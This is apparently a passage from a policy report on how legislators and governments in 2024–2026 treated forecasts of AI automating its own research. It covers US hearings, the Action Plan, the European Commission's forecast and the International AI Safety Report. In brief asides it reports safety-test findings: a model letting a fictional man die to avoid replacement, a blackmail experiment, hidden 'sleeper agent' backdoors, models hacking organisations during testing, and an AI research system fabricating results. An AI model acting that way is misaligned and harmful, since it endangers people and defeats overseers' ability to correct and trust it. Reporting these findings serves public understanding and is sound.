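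He backed this with METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and he expected AI to reach a full eight-hour workday in 8 to 14 months at the current rate of doubling. He did not mention that METR's figures are based on a 50% success rate. METR's measure had passed a full workday by early 2026, sooner than he had projected.

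In June, Clark, a company executive, gave one committee a date for the arrival of transformative AI, and its members never asked how he had worked it out. Three months later, Hammond cited Clark's testimony as evidence to another committee.

Mace asked Hammond a series of connected questions about the "singularity", which Elon Musk had claimed could come as early as 2026. She asked him to define the word and say when he expected it. He gave two meanings, one being the point at which AIs can build their own successors. He thought 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like the singularity within the decade. He leaned towards 2029, the year the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted in 1999 for human-level AI. When Mace asked what worried him most about reaching that point, he said losing control of the AIs, or powerful capabilities spreading faster than institutions could adapt. She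 then turned to the hacking of power grids, and did not ask which trends pointed to 2029.

A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, wrongly told Hammond that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026. McGuire immediately asked the other witnesses for their dates, so no one corrected him. Turner Lee and Fabrizio both expected it to take longer.

Eric Burlison of Missouri read aloud I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion and asked for recent examples of AI improving itself. Hammond cited the code that AI already wrote for engineers at the leading companies, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes algorithms and had produced a new mathematical result. Both examples show AI helping with research, which falls short of an AI building a better successor. Burlison entered an article on AlphaEvolve into the record, then talked about how tractors had changed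 farm work.

Turner Lee was the only witness to express outright doubt about AGI, calling herself "far more skeptical" of it because "we just do not know enough". That is a good reason for uncertainty, but it counts against confident forecasts that AGI is far off as well as those that it is near. No member asked her to respond to METR's figures, or asked Hammond why success on measurable tasks should carry over to research whose value is hard to measure.

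### Hearings on other subjects, 2026

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, appeared before the House Science Committee's research subcommittee on 14 January 2026. He was well placed to say whether the administration believed the forecasts. The main moments listed in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) concern state AI laws, foreign regulation, the government's stakes in private companies and sexual images made with Musk's chatbot Grok. Neither that list nor the four senior members' opening statements mention AI doing AI research. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Haley Stevens, objected to a $325 million budget cut at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

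A House Oversight subcommittee held a less formal roundtable on 16 April 2026. Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and several members were alarmed. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought that in running the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026, reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min). Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted serious federal funding for safety research. Beall, appearing before Congress again, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if members did not act on national security.

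On 4 June a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on cyberattacks that included evidence relevant to the developers' claims. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, testified that the most productive engineers now directed fleets of AI agents instead of writing code, and that Google said AI generated 75% of its new code. He was concerned about how many security flaws this code would contain. Chris Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum is supported by the leading developers, told members that the newest models' hacking abilities matched forecasts made more than a year earlier and should have surprised nobody (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). If he is right, forecasts based on trends deserve some respect, though predicting progress in hacking is easier than predicting when AI will replace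 researchers.

### Who testified, and what nobody asked for

No witness at the 2024 hearing or the two House hearings of 2025 was then leading research at a frontier developer. Saunders and Toner had left OpenAI, and Toner told Hawley that her confidentiality obligations limited what she could say. Clark ran policy at Anthropic. The other witnesses in 2025 came from think tanks, an advocacy group and a trade association, and had to rely largely on what the companies published.

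Members pressed witnesses on alarming behaviour in safety tests. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about an experiment in which a model let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced. Clark replied that the company put its models in extreme scenarios to study them, and Krishnamoorthi kept asking until Clark said yes. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment, Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it openly. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can hide such "sleeper agent" behaviour in a model, and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to test for it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Anthropic had already published all three findings, so the questions brought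 out little that was new, though they made the findings better known in Congress. Clark's reassurance about blackmail depended on companies continuing to publish voluntarily.

Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about conflicts of interest involving colleagues who had worked for the Biden administration or for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. No member of the select committee asked whether a company that sells AI gains when legislators believe Clark's prediction that much stronger AI is about two years away. Hawley had raised that kind of conflict of interest the year before.

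No one at either of the 2025 House hearings asked for internal data on automated research, such as what share of experiments AI ran without help, how much computing power those experiments used, or whether new models were arriving faster as a result. When Khanna asked what to do about jobs, Clark suggested that Congress seek more data from AI companies, including Anthropic, on the work people used their systems for. Khanna answered, "Data is fine," and asked whether Clark had any other ideas.

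A witness in Canada also relied on the companies' stated aims. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, urged the House of Commons ethics committee to "fully arrest" the development of superintelligence, nationally and internationally, and treated the companies' open pursuit of it as reason enough. In the answer published by openparliament.ca, a website that records Canadian parliamentary proceedings, he argued that the companies' research departments advertised superintelligence as their main goal and that their staff bragged about it at parties. These claims are little evidence of how close the companies are to building it. Unlike most of the American exchanges, his answer did not mention a race with China.

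On 10 August 2026, 19 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would also testify (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their reasons were that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations during testing, in Anthropic's case without the company noticing for months, and that AI threatened to displace millions of workers. The letter does not mention recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI's own deadline for an AI research intern was by then weeks away.

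## The Trump administration's first answer, from January 2025 to spring 2026

In its last months, the Biden administration treated much more powerful AI as something the government should prepare for. President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, a few weeks before the USCC proposed its Manhattan Project. The White House (2024) said the memorandum was premised on the view that advances at the frontier would have significant implications for national security "in the near future". The memorandum's text, which the think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2024), concedes that nobody can predict technological change with certainty but says the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating".

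One instruction in the memorandum concerned AI that builds AI. The White House told the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to test at least two frontier models within 180 days and before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The last item is narrower than automated AI R&D because it covers only building other dangerous models. The tests were also voluntary, and would have shown little about how a company was using a model internally. Still, the instruction made AI that builds AI part of official testing, with the results going to the president's national security adviser. The deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS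 pointed out that such deadlines depended on the next administration.

In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during their time in office and that "the next team" would have to address. In the interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein spoke of a two-to-three-year time frame. Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came but thought Klein was too certain that it was close.

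Biden's officials also wanted to beat China. Paul Scharre of CNAS observed that much of their memorandum was about the risk of falling behind competitors. Trump kept that aim but dropped much of the accompanying concern about safety.

### Vance in Paris

On his first day in office, Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

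Vance ranked AI alongside the steam engine, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. Unlike a steam engine, though, the AI that developers were forecasting could design a better version of itself. Vance also said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point". He was talking about jobs in general, but if he was right, AI would not replace AI researchers either, and the forecasts of fully automated AI R&D were wrong.

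He argued against early regulation, saying that excessive rules could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and that restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. In a recording on Dailymotion, he advises that when a "massive incumbent" requests a safety rule, governments should ask whom it would help. The EU's data protection law, for example, he said, left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, so some blocked European users.

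Vance's best-known line in the speech was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The line heads The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. But he added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House released the administration's full policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025. The plan starts from the premise that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. Winning therefore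 meant having the chips, models and applications that everyone used, whereas the USCC had wanted the country to reach AGI first.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Like Vance, they expected AI to complement workers rather than replace them.

The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement or automated AI research. The closest passage, which is about other sciences, says that general-purpose models "show promise in formulating hypotheses and designing experiments" and recommends automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry, materials science and neuroscience. Much of AI research also consists of forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and AI experiments should be easier to automate than chemistry because they run on computers, but the plan does not make this point.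 A separate passage on funding research into new kinds of AI does not mention AI doing that research.

The administration did take some dangers seriously. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a military research programme to understand and control AI systems, mainly because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence. It also assigns the intelligence agencies, CAISI and other bodies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. That could include finding out whether Chinese systems can do AI R&D, as Jack Clark had asked the House select committee a month earlier. Clark had also wanted the government to study the risks of automated AI R&D at home, but the plan does not recommend this.

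By this time the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tested frontier models in partnership with their developers, but the risks it was supposed to look for had changed, which mattered more than the new name. The plan names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. It omits two risks that were on Biden's list, systems acting autonomously and models that automate the development of other dangerous models. CAISI was also given work on Chinese models, including checks for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

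CAISI could still have tested for automated AI R&D, because the plan's list only gives examples and the plan also calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". But developers had been publicly forecasting automated AI R&D for a year, so the risk was not unforeseen.

### What the administration had carried out by August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. Even the completed ones were administrative outputs, such as published guidance or a new programme, and the review found much less evidence of finished data centres or trained workers.

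CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had also released a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies used these results. The National Science Foundation had announced a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely, and Trump had launched the Genesis Mission. The government was paying to automate research in several sciences while leaving the automation of AI research to AI developers.

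The administration also worked to remove state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge. The next month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of those laws. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the administration's requests also covered child protection, censorship, data centres and workforce training, but not automated AI research.

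### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

Sacks, a technology investor before he joined the White House, argued in a long post on X on 9 August 2025 that the frightening forecasts had failed. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier. Axios reported on the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted and endorsed it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

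"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. In these narratives, as he described them, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, and developers kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" during a rapid takeoff. Models were also becoming more specialised, with different strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics.

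He added that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they did not choose their own goals. People had to supply the context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat the process. He considered both AGI and predictions of mass job losses overhyped, but acknowledged that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

The close competition was evidence against any forecast that AI would by then be giving the leading company a large and growing advantage in research, because rivals would have struggled to overtake such a company every few months. But the developers' forecasts were about what would happen once AI could do the research itself, which they expected between 2026 and 2028. None of these dates had passed in August 2025, so the lack of a takeoff could not show that the forecasts had failed.

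Close competition is also weak evidence of how fast the whole field is moving, because if five companies automate their research at the same pace, they can all speed up and stay level.

Mowshowitz objected in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* that dismissing near-term AGI now seemed to be an official White House position. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, had called it "disproven". Mowshowitz compared this to someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is probably coming, knows nobody who has it by February 2020 and decides that it was a false alarm. The comparison shows why an early lack of cases is poor reassurance, but not that the AI forecasts are right. He also complained that people who rejected "imminent" AGI often said, when pressed, that they meant a very short period, yet made policy as if AGI were decades away.

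#### How the argument looks at the end of 2026

Sacks was right that no company would soon get far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at the front, and people still set the research goals at both companies.

Sacks's description of models as needing constant supervision has proved less accurate. OpenAI's agents now complete some several-hour tasks without human intervention, and METR tentatively credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. AI now contributes much more to its own development than Sacks suggested. But the acceleration METR found is far short of the tenfold speedup Aschenbrenner expected, and a rapid takeoff has not happened.

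Some dangers also arose without a takeoff. In 2026, while several companies were still competing closely, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations during testing.

In November 2025 Sacks moved from arguing about the evidence to questioning motives. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) described as an alleged network of wealthy donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The funding is a reason to examine the donors' claims carefully, but it is not evidence about whether AI will soon automate AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race.

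### The case for waiting

Much of the administration's reasoning holds up even if Sacks was wrong about the forecasts. Legislators who wrote detailed rules in 2025 would have had to guess which abilities would matter and how to measure them. Bad guesses can stay in law for years, and patients and businesses are harmed if useful products arrive late. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for choosing "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to build new things without first proving them safe.

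Compliance is also a greater burden on small companies, since a company with ten employees may need much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand to understand a new law. A witness for the R Street Institute, testifying to the House in May 2025, warned that American developers could get squeezed between European and state rules. American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of that year. The witness asked Congress for a "learning period" during which states could not impose excessive AI regulation.

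Sacks's case for competition was in effect a safety argument. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power, which is harder to form when several strong companies compete. The argument is a serious one for anyone who worries that the first company to automate its research will dominate the others, because rules that drive out smaller rivals could cause the same concentration of power.

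But these arguments work better against broad regulation than against a narrow duty to disclose. Congress could require only the few largest developers to report how much of their AI research is automated. The five companies Sacks counted could easily afford this, and start-ups would have no new costs. The rule could still be badly written, a risk CSET's researchers raised about reporting requirements, but it would not protect incumbents from competition.

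Vance's question about who benefits also applies to deregulation. Sam Altman and other executives asked the Senate in May 2025 to regulate AI lightly. The day after the Action Plan came out, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise from the technology industry. It quoted Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, calling Trump America's "unique advantage". Large companies can gain from strict rules or from having none, so their support for a policy does not show whether it is good.

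Competition also does not make AI easier to control. Each of five competing companies can lose control of a system, and each has a reason to rush its safety work if the others are close behind.

The most serious weakness in the case for waiting is that it depends on someone watching for evidence that the wait should end. Sacks said the situation could change, but he didn't say what level of automation would change his mind, and the Action Plan didn't assign anyone to measure automation inside American companies. The test that Biden had ordered would have been a modest start on measuring it.

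In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of acting as "chief enabler" of AI companies' race to AGI. It also argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does. Both presidents did promote American AI companies, though only Biden ordered tests for models that could build other dangerous models.

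In March 2026 Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new Mythos system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to a Wilson Center account that cites people involved in the discussions. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos that spring because of its hacking ability. The Action Plan already listed cyberattacks as a risk, so officials could take the warning seriously without accepting any forecast about self-improving AI. By early June, Fortune was calling Sacks the "former AI czar".

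## The European Commission President's forecast and the scientists who asked her to withdraw it

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and budget and enforces part of its AI Act. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance told the Paris summit that AI would never replace human beings, she told the same audience, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

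By 20 May she no longer attributed this expectation to others and was presenting it as the Commission's own. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year." The date had barely moved since Paris.

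### What she used the forecast for

Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and it had committed 90% of the current budget in advance, based on conditions in 2019 and 2020. Less than 4% was flexible. She gave AI and natural disasters as examples of why the EU needed more room to adapt.

Her argument does not depend on AI approaching human reasoning in 2026. She said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, which is a good reason to keep money in reserve even if AI stalls. A confident forecast for the following year fits awkwardly with that argument.

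If she believed the forecast, she had harder questions to address than how much money to hold back. AI that reasoned about as well as people might be able to do much of the research that produces better AI, but she did not mention this in either speech. In Paris she had used the forecast to introduce an investment plan. The Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged, and it would support "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. She spoke of a "global race for AI" and thought Europe could lead it by using AI in industry.

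### How the Commission's sources came to light

A columnist for the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie mocked the forecast within about a week of the budget speech. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast.

The Commission took about three months to reply, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It attributed the estimate to its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montréal professor who has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

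Amodei, Altman and Huang run companies that benefit when governments and investors expect rapid progress. Anthropic's date of late 2026 or early 2027 was the developer forecast closest to the Commission's "next year".

The ICCL also noticed that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Commission had not disclosed its use of AI in a public document. A Commission spokesperson answered that staff used AI in their daily work with human oversight and clear guidelines, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

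The link may mean that someone at the Commission used ChatGPT to look for sources supporting the forecast after the ICCL asked for them, though one link is too little evidence to be sure. In that case, the four names show how the Commission later defended the forecast, and may not show what von der Leyen's speechwriters had read when they wrote it.

### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract her statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that the letter had 73 signatories from Europe, including the UK, and North America. Within a week it had more than 200. Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

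The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They argued that repeating such claims unchecked damaged the Commission's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge, and that the Commission was adding to a speculative bubble. Besides a retraction, they wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims about AI carefully and seek impartial scientific advice.

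The signatories' best argument was their fear that Commission officials would find it harder to judge AI companies' claims about their products once the president had publicly endorsed the companies' view of where AI was heading. Officials have to judge such claims when they enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, with the help of a code of practice that developers can sign, and when they buy AI for the Commission's own staff. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, noted that von der Leyen had also pushed for precautions, including a call in 2023 for companies to adopt a code of conduct quickly.

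The letter was weaker on the forecast itself. It named the three chief executives but left out Bengio, who did not run a company selling AI models or chips. His presence on the Commission's list means that the Commission had cited more than marketing, although it does not make the forecast right. The letter also contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof". Nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology, so that standard would also rule out a prediction of slow progress.

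There was also some empirical evidence. Two months before the budget speech, METR published measurements showing rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. These were mostly software tasks with clear answers, so applying the result to human reasoning in general requires a further argument. The signatories could fairly have called that argument unproven, but calling the hype "baseless" went too far.

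The scientists also criticised claims about AGI and "superintelligence", although von der Leyen had used neither word in the budget speech. The Commission had referred to AGI in its AI Continent plan, which expects the next frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence" (quoted in Shrishak and Birhane, 2025, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*). Kris Shrishak works on technology at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Abeba Birhane runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin.

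#### Did the forecast cost anything?

Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation harms the public. The Commission expected to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI tool, which relies on cloud contracts that had cost it nearly €200 million. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, while data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

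Little of this can be traced to the forecast. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft the €200 million between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen gave either speech, and the Irish data centres were also running by then. Shrishak and Birhane also say that the Commission's "AI first" policy imposes AI on people regardless of merit, but the wording they quote only asks organisations to consider AI as "a potential solution" when making strategic decisions.

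The scientists have a stronger case on the plan to triple data centre capacity, because that decision does depend on how useful officials expect AI to become. But a government could want more data centres for ordinary business software and for AI well short of human reasoning. To show that the forecast misdirected public money, the scientists would need to identify a decision the Commission would have made differently without it.

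### The Commission's answer

A spokesperson responded that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that plans should allow for different scenarios and not depend on forecasts made five or ten years earlier.

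This fits von der Leyen's words only because she had said "approach". AI can approach human reasoning without reaching it, and several of her critics had treated the two as the same. MLex summarized her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning by 2026, and Combs describes her remark as being about superintelligence. But few people listening in May would have taken "we expect this to happen already next year" to mean only that older forecasts had been too slow. The spokesperson defended a more modest claim than von der Leyen had made, and did not withdraw the original. The modest claim would have supported the case for a flexible budget just as well.

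### Was the forecast right?

Independent forecasts from the time give some support to the spokesperson's version. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task without help. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, so expectations were moving quickly. They also depended on how the question was framed. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

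Someone who took "human reasoning" to mean matching people at everything would therefore have found 2026 possible but unlikely. Von der Leyen's earlier date of 2050 resembles the dates these surveys gave for machines that outdo people at every task. If it came from such a survey, she was comparing a forecast of AI that surpasses people with one of AI that only approaches human reasoning, and that difference would explain some of the 24-year change.

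"Human reasoning" can also mean success on problems that people solve by thinking hard, such as those in mathematics and programming. By this measure her forecast has held up well. In 2026 AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by autumn OpenAI's agents were completing some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

That June, prominent mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which sought more control over how their field uses AI. Leiden University (2026) quoted a statement that mathematics was among the disciplines most fundamentally affected by AI, through "automated proof generation and machine-generated reasoning". Press coverage of the declaration also reported complaints that OpenAI was not open about what it had done. Like the signatories of the 2025 letter, the mathematicians had doubts about the companies, but they were responding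 to machine reasoning that already existed.

A researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on and recognise when a method is failing. AI had made less progress at this by the end of 2026, and OpenAI still left such decisions largely to people. AI's abilities were close enough to human reasoning to justify the forecast's word "approach", but not to show that AI could replace the people making these decisions.

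Some cognitive scientists would instead mean that a machine works through a problem the way a person does. A correct proof does not show this, since a machine might find it by a very different process. The question matters for the study of the mind, but a budget planner mostly needs to know what AI can do.

### Did the Commission have good grounds?

The results of 2026 cannot show that the Commission was justified in making its forecast in May 2025. If it relied mainly on three executives who stood to gain, it could as easily have repeated a forecast that turned out wrong. The executives had seen unreleased models and may have known more than outsiders, but the Commission gave no sign that it had checked their claims.

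The Commission could have checked the forecast without difficulty by comparing the companies' dates with the survey of researchers and METR's measurements, and stating how far apart they were. Von der Leyen could also have kept the wording she used in Paris, "some expect", which was accurate and let the audience ask who expected this and what they had to gain. By saying "we expect", she gave the forecast the Commission's authority, and the ICCL took months to find out where the forecast had come from.

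The Commission was at least building better sources of advice. In mid-2025 it was still recruiting members for the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts through its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The panel's main job is to help enforce the Act, so it would not necessarily have checked a budget speech. The Commission's AI Office later convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which did assess where the technology was heading. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that the experts thought frontier AI was poised to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. That is also a strong claim, but the Commission attributed it to the forum and listed the forum's members.

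### A German minister

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, went further than von der Leyen's forecast, saying that machines already "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane objected that he offered no evidence.

His claim was harder to defend than von der Leyen's because people could check it against what AI could do in 2025, when even GPT-5 often failed at software tasks that would take a person a few hours. Wildberger endorsed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, in a speech about strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty, which includes depending less on American technology companies such as Nvidia.

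## The International AI Safety Report and other official scientific assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which summarises research on advanced AI for governments, gave no date for when AI would approach human reasoning. Yoshua Bengio wrote in it that AI capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The report came out in January, four months before von der Leyen gave such a date in her budget speech. Her staff could have consulted it, and Juha Heikkilä of the Commission's AI Office sat on its advisory panel. The next edition included more numbers on whether AI will speed up AI research, but the experts still disagreed.

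### How experts write the report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed in November 2023 to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The British government commissioned the resulting International AI Safety Report and runs its secretariat from the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. The interim report of May 2024 had 75 contributing experts, the first full edition of January 2025 had 96, and the second, published on 3 February 2026, had more than 100.

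More than 30 people wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies. The writing team chose which comments to accept, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility. Governments therefore have less control over the report than over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they approve line by line.

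The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the panel for the January 2025 report but declined to back the 2026 edition. The other 29 countries, including China, stayed. American researchers still helped write the new edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, so the withdrawal probably hurt the report's standing in Washington more than its contents.

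The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend specific policies, which makes it easier for countries with very different policies to support it. But this also prevents it from telling governments how much evidence should be enough. It sometimes comes close to giving advice, as when it called planning for several scenarios "essential" in 2026.

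They also put an asterisk next to any reference published by an AI company, and any preprint if at least half of its authors work for one. In January 2025, the studies of AI selecting training data and proposing research ideas had asterisks, while the main comparison of AI agents with human engineers did not. Readers can use the asterisks to see who stands to gain from a result, but they still have to judge whether it is sound.

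### The interim report and the first full edition

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report, appeared a month before Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The report's highlights did not mention AI doing AI research, but described a wide split among experts over the pace of progress. Some thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The highlights did not give the number of experts who held each view.

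The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, by Yoshua Bengio and others, had a subsection on the use of AI in AI research. It reported that developers increasingly used AI to automate and accelerate this research, and that the "effects on the pace of progress are understudied". Language models were writing code, choosing training data and replacing some of the human feedback used in training. One system had competed well with typical human teams in AI engineering contests.

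In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR made the most direct comparison by giving AI agents and expert engineers the same open-ended problems in AI research engineering. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, but the humans did better when both had eight hours or more. The humans improved much more with extra time, which matters because real research projects last weeks or months.

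The report's main text restated this as a finding that agents win on shorter tasks and lose on longer ones, which is slightly different because Wijk and colleagues had varied the time allowed for the same tasks. An agent that is ahead after two hours on a hard problem has made a good start, but it may not be able to finish other research tasks that take two hours.

Another evaluation included seven difficult tasks modelled on AI research and development, such as speeding up a neural network's code. OpenAI's o1 model made some progress on two of them but did not fully solve either. Nobody could tell from evidence like this whether AI was about to transform AI research, and "understudied" was a fair description.

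The International AI Safety Report covers evidence collected up to 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for its next model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report, writing that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He also wrote that the results made it more important to understand how developers' growing use of AI affects the speed of AI development.

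Bengio accepted the company's scores for o3 as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, but noted that there was no public information about how the model performed on real-world work. The risk assessments in the rest of the report were already out of date when it was published, and he told readers to bear that in mind.

### The key updates

By autumn 2025, Bengio and his two lead writers had conceded that the field was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report" (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*), and they began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, in October, covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, a November supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered safeguards and risk management.

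In the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems "remain complements to, rather than replacements for, human researchers". They cited an evaluation of a system designed to do research by itself, which found that its papers had shallow literature reviews, many of its experiments failed, and it occasionally made up results. Another study found that AI-generated research ideas scored lower on quality than published human ideas.

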